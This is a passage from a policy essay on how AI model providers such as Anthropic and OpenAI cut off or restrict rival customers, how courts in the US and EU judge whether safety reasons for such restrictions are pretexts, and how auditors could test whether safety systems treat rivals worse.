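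For part of June, the US government took this decision away from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says it couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

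### Windsurf and the rival's purchase

Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent competed with Claude Code, had annual revenue of about $100 million by April 2025. On 5 May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days, according to Ramzanali and Rajan.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a technology conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The two explanations are compatible. A company short of computing power would have to limit some customers, and OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf explains why Anthropic chose that one. Kaplan made no safety claim, so the decision wasn't a case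 of using safety as a pretext.

Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also wanted to help Claude Code. Anthropic certainly had that incentive, but the timing suggests its concern was OpenAI, because it had been willing to supply Windsurf while Windsurf looked likely to stay independent.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over an acquisition that never happened, and some frustrated users had already left for competitors. By November 2025 Windsurf was offering Claude models again.

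### A customer's customer

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. xAI was only a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer. Ramzanali and Rajan call the block an abuse of Anthropic's position as gatekeeper.

They don't give Anthropic's reason, but its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, and xAI builds one, Grok. If xAI's programmers were using Claude to write the software behind Grok, Anthropic could say it was enforcing its contract. Enforcing this rule is hard to distinguish from excluding a rival, because only a rival, or someone trying to become one, can break it.

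The headline of the VentureBeat report that Ramzanali and Rajan cite for the block also mentions "third-party harnesses". A harness is a program that sends a model tasks and acts on its answers, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own. VentureBeat described the outside programs' use of Claude as unauthorised, which again makes it a matter of contract. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee may have an ordinary financial reason for the restriction too, since a program can work through the night and a person usually doesn't. But the restriction also steers people towards the provider's own harness.

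### OpenAI, Cursor and SpaceX

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products from Microsoft and Google. The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide its forthcoming model, Astra, at all.

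OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company made the decision because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken contracts after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had too. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reports that he admitted xAI had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra as AI grows more capable. That comes close to a safety reason, but the rest of the notice is about contracts.

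OpenAI's worry was credible because the owner of a coding tool is well placed to collect the questions and answers that pass through it, and SpaceX already owned a company that had trained on OpenAI's answers. The timing has an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor only within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, about two and a half months, whereas Windsurf had five days.

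OpenAI also stood to gain from the cut-off, because Cursor's new owner wanted to beat Codex. While the cut-off was pending, OpenAI told developers they could still use its models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or installing Codex as an extension. The direct route covered chat and local agents but not autocomplete, cloud agents and several other features. This route only partly fits the stated reason for the cut-off, because answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled, though presumably fewer of them.

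When the cut-off deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

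Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms the reversal. SpaceX was as much a competitor in December as in August, so rivalry alone can't have decided the matter. The outcome fits the contract reason better, since new protections could reduce distrust but not competition. The reversal also means a less restrictive alternative was available, although SpaceX might not have accepted it without the threat of losing the models. OpenAI may also have wanted the revenue back.

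Anthropic kept supplying Cursor throughout. By Kaplan's reasoning about Windsurf, selling Claude to the owner of Grok should have been at least as odd. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggested that Anthropic's decision may reflect the value of SpaceX's computing power. If so, Anthropic, like most companies, supplies rivals only when it needs something from them. IDC also thought OpenAI's withdrawal gave SpaceX a stronger incentive to turn Grok into a direct competitor.

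### Sharing the names of copiers

xAI's use of OpenAI's answers was an example of distillation, which providers' terms forbid when the aim is a competing model. A company that distils a model needs a very large number of answers on many subjects, so a provider can look for accounts that send a steady stream of varied, machine-written requests, or for groups of accounts that seem to belong together. But a laboratory that tests models sends much the same kind of traffic, and so might a busy reseller or a start-up with an unusual product.

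In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect copying of their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The article described Chinese competitors as the main target. The companies shared the information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

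Sharing flags can stop a copier caught by one provider from opening an account with another. Suppose each of the three providers spots 40% of copiers, independently of the others. Without sharing, only about 6% of copiers would be shut out of all three services, compared with about 78% if a flag from one provider made all three refuse service.

Sharing verdicts also multiplies mistakes. Suppose each of the three providers wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. If they acted independently, all three would refuse the same honest customer about once in a million cases. With shared verdicts, one provider's flag would lead all three to refuse, so about 3% of honest customers would lose access to all of them. These numbers are invented, and real errors would overlap because providers look for similar signs, which would raise the first figure and lower the second. Menlo estimates that the three received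 88% of the money spent on access to models, so a customer they all refused would have few alternatives.

Antivirus companies had this problem when they copied each other's verdicts, and a shared list of companies that copy AI models would add another. Most names on a malware list belong to criminals who don't compete with antivirus companies. An accurate list of copiers would consist entirely of companies building models, all of them actual or would-be rivals of the firms that keep it. Finding competitors on the list therefore wouldn't be evidence of abuse, and an abusive entry would look like all the others. Some copying is also legitimate, since a company may train a small model on another model's answers if it is allowed to use them.

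The risk depends on what the companies exchange. If Google tells OpenAI which network addresses or patterns of requests to watch for, OpenAI can still examine its own customer and reach its own conclusion. If Google passes on a customer's name with a verdict, OpenAI may refuse a company it has never examined, and the two companies come closer to the kind of joint refusal that the law on agreements among rivals addresses. Bloomberg reports only that the companies share information to detect attempts at copying.

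### A duty to treat customers alike

*AI Neutrality*, by Ramzanali and Rajan for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, uses Windsurf as its main case. The proposal draws on net neutrality, the principle that an Internet provider should carry everybody's traffic on the same terms, and on older duties imposed on railways, telephone companies and inns. An AI provider that sells outside access to its models could not discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, price or quality. Its own products and the companies it has invested in would also count as customers.

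They include a sample bill, with a main clause modelled on the Communications Act of 1934. It would make it unlawful to "make any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges or practices, including rate limits and the versions of a model on offer. A provider could still sell different tiers of service at different prices. The bill would also forbid it to:

- sell a model in a bundle with a product that isn't needed to provide it;
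- favour its affiliates when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching to another provider's model or for using several at once;
- use private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their policies on quality, including who gets priority.

The exceptions cover several legitimate reasons to refuse service. A provider would not have to serve a company that a foreign adversary controls, or one on the US government's sanctions, export control or national security lists. It could also obey other laws and court orders. The exceptions are also meant to let providers act against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents, but the sample text has a drafting error that a legislator could fix in a few words. Read literally, it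 states that nothing in the bill requires a provider to protect against such activity, when it was presumably meant to state that nothing prevents a provider from doing so.

The harder cases fall outside the bill's exceptions. Trusted access excludes many harmless companies as well as dangerous ones, so Anthropic would have to argue that an organisation that hasn't passed its security checks isn't "similarly situated" to one that has. A court might well accept that, but the argument would be less help in explaining a choice between two equally secure applicants. OpenAI would have to make a similar argument about Cursor, because the bill has no exception for a customer whose owner has broken earlier contracts. No exception clearly covers Fable 5's limits on AI development either.

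Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement open, but suggest that Congress could allow private parties to sue. If it did, a company that a provider refused for good reason could claim that it was refused because it was a rival, and keep the provider in court for years, as Enigma did with Malwarebytes. Providers might then accept customers they should refuse.

### Would competition do the job?

Some observers think such a rule is unnecessary because a provider that mistreats its customers will lose them to the next company with a better model. In support of this view, OpenAI's share fell from half to about a quarter in two years, and Cursor would have kept Claude if OpenAI had left. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can be worse for customers than one long one, because AI moves so quickly that a few months' lead can become permanent. They give no example of this, and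 the market shares they cite suggest that leaders have so far been easy to overtake.

But rivalry between providers does less to protect the companies that buy their models when the providers also compete with those companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a coding agent, so every major supplier to an independent coding agent has a reason to want it to fail. Notice also matters, because a company that suddenly loses access to a model can lose customers before it finds a replacement. Some of Windsurf's customers switched to alternatives.

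Customers can also turn to open models, whose makers can't cut off access. Ramzanali and Rajan accept this and cite evidence that the gap with closed models has narrowed, but they add that some open models, such as Meta's Llama, come with licences that could in theory be used to discriminate. An open model that is slightly behind is good enough for most business software. It is a weaker substitute for a company that competes on having the best coding agent, or for a security team defending against attackers who may have a stronger model.

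The remaining objection is that companies are generally free to choose their customers, within the limits of the law on refusing to deal. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI would sound ordinary from a maker of almost anything else. A duty to supply rivals also reduces the reward for building a better model. And because the proposal applies to providers that offer outside access to a model, a provider could respond by keeping its strongest one for its own products and staff. Start-ups would then have less than they have now, though the provider would give up a great deal of revenue.

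Ramzanali and Wheeler want Congress and state legislatures to pass neutrality rules. They write that Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans the same sort of favouritism on other platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. Other European rules make it easier to change cloud providers, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they do nothing for customers whose provider drops them. A European company in Windsurf's position would probably have to rely on its contract or on general competition law.

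## How do courts and regulators tell a safety reason from a pretext?

A company shut out by a safety gate usually has to rely on general competition law because no special law protects it. Judges and competition authorities must then decide whether the gate owner's safety reason was genuine. They can seldom know the owner's motive directly, so they look at whether the stated reason explains what the owner did and whether a milder measure would have worked. American and European authorities ask similar questions but disagree about who has to prove the answers, which often decides the case.

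### The American method

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids a company to monopolise a market. Having a monopoly is legal, so a plaintiff must show both that the company has one and that it did something improper to get or keep it. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, set out how to judge what is improper. The case, *United States v. Microsoft*, concerned the ways Microsoft had protected Windows from Netscape's web browser. The court gave four steps:

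1. The plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed competition, which takes more than harm to one competitor.
2. The company may offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a product that customers like better. The justification has to be genuine.
3. The plaintiff tries to rebut it.
4. If the plaintiff can't, it may still win by showing that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Microsoft's licences stopped PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon or changing what people saw when they first started a computer. Microsoft said such changes would undermine Windows as a stable and consistent product, which is close to a safety reason. Its only evidence was one of its own documents, about PC makers who were careless about what they installed. The judges pointed out that rearranging icons doesn't change the code already in Windows, and rejected the reason. They accepted a narrower rule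 against replacing the whole Windows desktop with another interface at start-up.

Microsoft was also not held liable for having Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer for users who had chosen Netscape's browser. It explained that Windows' help and update features relied on technology Netscape lacked, and the government offered the appeals court no rebuttal. A company that controls access to a platform can nearly always produce figures on malware or fraud, and a rival that replies only that the company is a competitor will lose because it hasn't rebutted them.

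The judges also said that their concern was the effect of Microsoft's conduct, and that evidence of intent mattered only where it helped them understand that effect. In the Enigma case, by contrast, an alleged bad motive was enough to take away Malwarebytes' immunity under Section 230. Under antitrust law, a spiteful e-mail is weak evidence if the restriction did not harm competition, and even a sincere safety reason can fail as a defense.

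The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, had set a stricter test for a justification. In his *Conclusions of Law* (2000), he looked for business motives that "explain the full extent" of the exclusion. The appeals court overturned part of his judgment, but the phrase is a good guide to what the owner of a safety gate should be able to show. Fear of infected apps explains why a store blocks an infected app, but not why it also blocks the same developer's clean apps, unless the store has some reason to distrust the developer.

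### When the reason doesn't fit the rule

The best-known American discussion of pretext is in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak had stopped selling spare parts to independent firms that repaired its photocopiers, saying it wanted to maintain high-quality service and avoid blame for other people's botched repairs. The U.S. Supreme Court found several reasons to doubt this. There was evidence that the independent firms did good work and that some customers preferred them. Kodak also sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, although those customers were just as likely to blame Kodak for a bad repair.

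Kodak's arguments also contradicted each other. It said it couldn't exploit its customers because they could work out what a machine would cost over its lifetime, but it defended its parts policy by saying the same customers couldn't tell a faulty machine from a faulty repair.

The Court decided only that a jury could reasonably find Kodak's reason false, which was enough to send the case to trial. Kodak lost at trial. On appeal in 1997, it offered a new justification, that it had been protecting its patents, but this failed too. Its parts manager had testified that patents hadn't crossed his mind when the policy began.

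A rival can use the Kodak argument whenever a safety system blocks or warns about its product but not others that carry the same risk. Google's Play Protect, for example, warned people about Aptoide's store but not about Samsung's or Amazon's. That would count against Google only if the three stores were about equally dangerous, and showing that would take evidence about the stores. Kodak couldn't defend itself by claiming a difference in risk, because a bad repair does the same harm whoever does it.

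### Does a company have to supply its rivals?

A gate owner may also argue that it owes competitors nothing, and American courts are quite sympathetic to this argument. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) concerned a complaint that Verizon, a telephone company, had filled its rivals' orders late or not at all to keep customers away from them. The Court held that antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both sides from investing, requires judges to set prices and terms, and gets competitors talking to each other, which can lead to collusion.

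A company's right to refuse to deal with rivals has limits. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four mountains at a ski resort had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It cancelled the ticket and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. Ending a profitable arrangement suggested that it was giving up money now to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and found that Verizon's conduct fell well outside it, because Verizon had dealt with its rivals only when a law forced it to.

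Anthropic's break with Windsurf looks more like Aspen than Verizon, because Anthropic had sold Claude to Windsurf by choice and kept selling it to other companies. But Windsurf would still have had to show that Anthropic had a monopoly, and an estimated 40% share of business spending on models is too small. If Anthropic was short of computing power, as it said, it also gave up no profit by serving other customers instead. Fable 5's limit on help with AI development would be even harder to challenge, because the model went on sale with the limit and no rival had ever had it without one.

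### Apple's security reasons

Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 over rules requiring iPhone apps to come from Apple's store and use its payment system. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who tried the case in 2021 without a jury, found that the rules harmed competition. Apple had kept its operating margins above 75% for years and had shut out stores that might have charged less. But she accepted that Apple had adopted the rules partly to protect security and privacy. She gave weight to human review, which can catch scams that a malware scanner would miss because the code is harmless.

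In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected Epic's argument that security is a social goal and that antitrust law should consider only competitive ones. It reasoned that Apple competes partly by promising that iPhones are safer. In surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were an important part of choosing a device, and Epic's own chief executive testified that they were one reason he bought an iPhone. The judges said that people who prefer lower prices and a more open system can buy an Android phone.

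The Ninth Circuit also held that a reason can be partly pretextual. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted that Apple wanted payment for its intellectual property, but not that this explained a 30% commission. The appeals court added that a weak or vague justification makes it easier for the plaintiff to propose an alternative. A court could likewise accept the general purpose of a safety gate but reject a particular rule.

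Epic lost on the question of whether Apple had a less restrictive alternative. It pointed to the Mac, where Apple's automatic notarisation lets people get software from anywhere. Epic said Apple could add human review to the Mac system, but hadn't worked out in any detail how this would operate or how Apple would be paid. The court required an alternative to be "virtually as effective" for the defendant's purpose, a standard that the American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises.

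Less than a year later, Apple introduced much the same thing on iPhones in the EU, where notarisation includes a human check and Apple's newest terms include a commission. This shows that the alternative was practical, though it doesn't prove that notarisation protects people as well as the App Store does, and Apple has always said that it doesn't. Epic lost largely because it had to prove in advance that a system only Apple could build would be practical.

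### A warning designed to sound scary

Epic won one claim in 2021, under California's unfair competition law. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers put links in their apps to other ways of paying. In January 2024 Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026), it also limited developers to a single plain text link. Anyone who tapped the link saw a full-screen warning that Apple wasn't responsible for the privacy or security of purchases made on the web.

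Everything in that warning was true. But when Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of her order in April 2025, she quoted the messages in which its staff discussed the wording. One employee recommended "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had asked for a line saying that Apple's privacy and security standards didn't apply to web purchases. The judge concluded that Apple had designed the screen to put people off, and allowed it only a neutral message telling users they were going to another company's site.

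The judge who had accepted Apple's security reasons in 2021 rejected its security warning four years later, mostly because the evidence was different. In 2021 Apple had witnesses and surveys showing that its customers cared about security. In 2025 the judge had messages from the people who wrote the warning. Strong wording alone doesn't prove a pretext, because a gate owner that really wants to protect people also needs a warning strong enough to make them stop. The messages mattered because nobody in them was worried about a danger to users.

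The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. It agreed that Apple acted in bad faith but called some of the judge's restrictions too broad, in an opinion reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on one question, about civil contempt, as reported in Mealey's *High Court Limits Review In Epic, Apple Antitrust Row* (2026). A ruling for Apple on that question would not change the fact that it wrote the messages.

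### Why Google lost where Apple won

Epic brought a similar case against Google and won. The jury found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and billing on Android, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2025. Google had also defended its conduct on security grounds, arguing that its warnings about apps from outside its store protected people. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody knows whether the jurors disbelieved this argument or thought it was irrelevant.

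Google's conduct was harder to defend as a security measure. It had paid phone makers and game developers in ways that kept rival stores weak, and paying a phone maker not to install a competitor's store doesn't stop malware. Google had also let its employees' internal chats delete themselves, and the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

Apple had never let other stores onto the iPhone and mostly won, whereas Google had let them onto Android, obstructed them and lost. These results are consistent with *Trinko*, under which a company that has never voluntarily dealt with its rivals is safer than one that started and then stopped. But together they give an owner an odd incentive to close its system from the beginning, when nobody can yet compare how it treats different rivals.

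After Google lost at trial, Judge James Donato's order put the burden on Google to justify any requirement that a rival store challenges. In Europe, the largest platforms bear nearly the same burden even if no one has won a trial against them.

### The car app that Google wouldn't admit

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The leading case on safety reasons involves Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, which made an app for finding and booking electric car charging points. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's dashboard. Google refused, at first because Android Auto accepted only media and messaging apps from outside companies. It later cited safety concerns and the need to spend scarce resources on a new template, a standard layout that keeps a category of apps usable while driving. Google Maps, which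 also helps drivers find charging points, was already on Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021.

An Italian court referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 (case C-233/23). Under older case law, a dominant company had to share something only if competitors couldn't do without it. The Court held that this condition doesn't apply to a platform that its owner has opened to other companies, even if an app could survive without the platform and would only be more attractive with it.

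Google could still refuse, but only if admitting the app would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was impossible for some other technical reason. The lack of a template wasn't enough, because Google would have to build one within a reasonable time and could charge a fair price for it. Google had released a template for charging apps in 2020, while the Italian authority was still investigating, which made it hard to argue that it couldn't support them safely.

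### Rules that make the owner prove it

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", including Apple and Google. Article 6(4) requires them to allow third-party app stores and apps from outside their own stores. They may take measures to stop these from endangering the device or its operating system, but the measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the company must properly justify them. According to the law's preamble, the company must also show that no less restrictive means exist. In *Epic v. Apple*, by contrast, Epic had to prove that Apple could have used less restrictive means.

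The exception is also narrow. It protects the integrity of the device, which covers a malware scan but not Apple's complaint that the buttons in Epic's store looked too much like its own. A separate clause covers settings that help users protect themselves, but only if those settings are off by default. Samsung isn't a designated gatekeeper, so the rule doesn't apply to its Auto Blocker, but a gatekeeper that turned on a similar setting by default would have trouble justifying it.

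Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to the phone's features that its own products have, free of charge, with a similar exception for integrity. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. Apple said this would put users' privacy at risk and challenged the decision in court.

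Pretext hardly matters under these articles, because even an honest safety measure breaks the law if it goes further than it needs to. The Commission therefore doesn't have to search old messages for proof that Apple was insincere, but it must judge engineering questions that Apple knows far more about.

Japan takes a similar approach. Its smartphone law, which came fully into force in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores. They can still restrict rivals to protect cybersecurity, privacy or young people if they couldn't easily do so in a less restrictive way. The mention of young people would have helped Apple in the dispute over Screen Time apps, but Apple's later decision to allow those apps under conditions would have counted against it.

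The EU's Digital Services Act instead governs procedure. A service that hosts other people's content, including an app store, must tell users why it removed or demoted their content, which rule it applied and whether software made the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and can't leave the answer to software alone. A written reason is useful evidence later, because the company can't easily switch to a better one in court, as Kodak tried to do with its patents.

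The duty to give reasons doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. It makes sense not to explain a spam filter to spammers, but a rival mistaken for a spammer also gets no explanation. The law probably doesn't cover a browser's list of dangerous sites or a phone's malware scanner either, since neither hosts the content it flags. The law would not have helped the makers of Immich, the photo program that Google's list flagged.

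### What has given companies away

Five kinds of evidence have done most of the work in these cases:

- Timing. An Apple finance executive testified that the company hadn't settled on its 27% commission until January 2024. Its documents showed that it had chosen the figure the previous July.
- Internal documents, such as the messages about the scary warning. Missing documents can hurt too, as Google found.
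- Uneven enforcement. Kodak trusted its customers with spare parts but not the firms that repaired machines for a living.
- Refusal of a workable alternative. The Aspen company turned down even the full retail price, and Google's template for charging apps proved that it could have made one.
- Exemption of the owner's own products. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it makes apps ask permission to track people. It accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim. But other companies' apps often had to ask twice, while Apple at first didn't ask at all before collecting data through its own.

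Timing is the easiest of these to misread. A company often discovers a danger while building its own product, so if it introduces a safety rule and a competing product together, both may have come from the same work. A company can also have innocent reasons for exempting its own products, because it knows where its own code came from. The French case against Apple was stronger than most because Apple's rule protected people from being tracked without consent, and people need that protection no matter who is tracking them.

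Owners control most of the documents, and well-advised owners are careful about what they write. Unequal treatment is therefore especially important, because it is the only item on the list that outsiders can sometimes observe.

### One invented case under both laws

Suppose a company called Halden makes the operating system on 70% of a country's phones. For years it has let password managers, apps that store people's passwords, fill in those passwords automatically. In March it launches a password manager of its own. In June a criminal's fake password manager steals the passwords of 40,000 people, and Halden stops every password manager but its own from filling in passwords. Its rivals offer to pay for a yearly independent inspection of their apps, but Halden refuses. Experts estimate that inspections would prevent about 90% of the thefts that the ban prevents. Nobody finds an e-mail revealing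 Halden's motive for the ban.

In the United States, a 70% share is probably enough for a monopoly, and the rivals can easily show that people stopped using their products. Halden would reply that the ban protects users, citing the 40,000 victims of the June theft. After *Epic v. Apple*, a court would almost certainly accept this as a legitimate reason. The March launch looks suspicious, but the theft explains the ban at least as well. So the rivals have to prove that inspections would be virtually as effective without costing Halden much more. They must defend the 90% estimate against Halden's experts, then persuade the judge that the other 10%, or 4,000 people in an attack of the same size, doesn't matter. They would probably lose. The judge could still weigh the harm against the benefit, but American courts seldom decide a case that way.

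In the EU, Halden would bear the burden of proof. It had opened its system to password managers, so under the Android Auto ruling it could exclude them only if admitting them would actually compromise security and it couldn't build a safe way to admit them. If it were a gatekeeper, it would also have to show that a total ban was strictly necessary. It could fairly argue that inspections are less protective than a ban and so aren't a true substitute. But the ban must also be proportionate, so Halden would need to explain why preventing the last tenth of the thefts justified excluding every competitor. It would probably lose, or have to design an inspection scheme under the Commission's supervision.

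The results differ on the same facts because of that last tenth. American law requires the rivals to explain it away, while EU law requires Halden to show that it outweighs the harm to competition. If the experts are right, the EU result means that some people will lose their passwords so that others can choose between password managers. The two systems would differ even more if Halden were smaller. With a 55% share, it would probably escape Section 2, whereas EU courts normally presume that a company with more than half the market is dominant.

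### When rivals agree on safety

In all these cases one company made the decision. An agreement between competitors falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which doesn't require anyone to have a monopoly, and safety is a much weaker defence there. The Ninth Circuit explained why when it ruled for Apple, by contrasting Apple with a society of engineers that in the 1970s forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because a defendant can't justify limiting competition by claiming that competition itself is bad, and said the engineers should take it to Congress. Apple's reason survived because Apple was using security to compete with Android.

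AI companies that share information about customers who copy their models may each decide alone to drop a customer, but courts would be much more sceptical of a joint decision to refuse one. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that joint action raises greater competition concerns and is easier to remedy, since a judge can simply order the group to admit the outsider on equal terms.

A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 goes further and challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, as described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow their progress together and spend more effort on safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Four people who pay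 for the companies' chatbots are suing on behalf of all such subscribers in the country, and say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. According to Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, they also say the coordination began months before the essay.

The plaintiffs must first prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies may legally behave alike, and four executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily promised each other anything. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in reply that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. That reply may help the plaintiffs, but it could mean only that each company can improve its own safety now, which is plainly legal.

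If there was an agreement to slow down, the engineers' case is a serious problem for the companies. They would be arguing that competition to build AI is dangerous, and the Supreme Court said that kind of argument should go to Congress. The US government has also treated delay as a harm. In 1969 it sued the big car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting anything. The car makers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas the AI companies say that slowing down makes AI safer. An agreement on shared safety tests, with each company free to move as fast as it could pass them, would be much easier to defend.

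The subscribers' claim for damages also has a weakness. They bought access to existing products, and a court may find it too speculative to put a price on models that nobody has built. Their lawyers object to the companies' private agreement, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. The judge will have to consider these issues on a motion to dismiss, the usual next step, before anyone examines whether the slowdown would make AI safer.

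## What tests can show that a safety system treats rivals worse?

Outsiders can sometimes detect unequal treatment, but not by comparing how often a gate blocks each group's files, because one group may submit a larger share of harmful files. Suppose 3% of one rival's files are harmful and 1% of everyone else's are. A gate that catches 90% of harmful files and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones, whoever made them, will block 2.9% of the rival's files and 1.1% of the others'. The gate blocks the rival more than two and a half times as often, even though it treats everyone's files alike. Equal block rates can also hide unequal treatment. If none of the rival's files were harmful and the gate still blocked 1.1% of them, the two rates would match even though every block of the rival was a mistake.

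A count of which messages reach the inbox can't show whether one political party's e-mail was more like spam. Groups with a stake in the result still publish such counts. In March 2026 Inbox.GOP, which monitors what happens to Republican fundraising e-mail, reviewed more than 12,000 messages and reported a serious bias against Republican ones, according to Townhall, a conservative news site.

Researchers can test a bank for discrimination by comparing lending rates for Black and white applicants who have the same credit score, income and savings. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls this a benchmark test. It fails when the lender relies on something the researchers haven't measured. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of police who search people who act evasively. If evasiveness is a reliable sign of contraband and is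 more common in one group, but is missing from the data, even fair searches will look biased. Benchmark tests of safety systems are especially unreliable because these systems use many signals that outsiders never see.

### Counting only harmless items

An auditor can control for differences in risk by comparing only harmless items. Experts examine a sample from the rival and from comparable companies and decide which items are harmless. The auditor then compares how often the safety system flagged each company's harmless items. The experts mustn't know who made each item, because someone who distrusts a company will call its doubtful items harmful, which removes from the count the items the system may have misjudged. They also shouldn't look at other security products' verdicts, since vendors have sometimes copied each other.

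This test assumes that the experts are right and that both groups' harmless items are equally easy to mistake for harmful ones. The second assumption is often false. A start-up's first installer looks more like new malware than the fortieth release of a famous program does. A higher error rate for the start-up would prove that the system hurts it more, but not that the owner applies a different rule to it.

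The bigger difficulty is finding enough items. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 0.2% of most companies' harmless items ($p_1$) and 0.4% of a rival's ($p_2$). The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of items needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.00598}{0.002^2} \approx 11{,}700$$

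where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that go with the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Even with 11,700 harmless items in each group, the auditor would expect only about 23 wrong flags in one and 47 in the other.

A company that releases one build a week would need 225 years to produce 11,700 builds. The auditor could instead pool 234 items from each of 50 rivals, which tests whether the owner treats rivals as a class worse but gives little evidence about any one of them. Pooled items are also less informative than the same number of independent ones, because a gate that wrongly flags one of a company's builds will probably wrongly flag the next. Larger gaps take far fewer items to detect. If the gate flagged 2% of the rival's harmless items instead of 0.4%, roughly 500 items per group would be enough. A small company can therefore hope to prove gross mistreatment by this method, but not a doubling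 of a low error rate.

### The same item under two names

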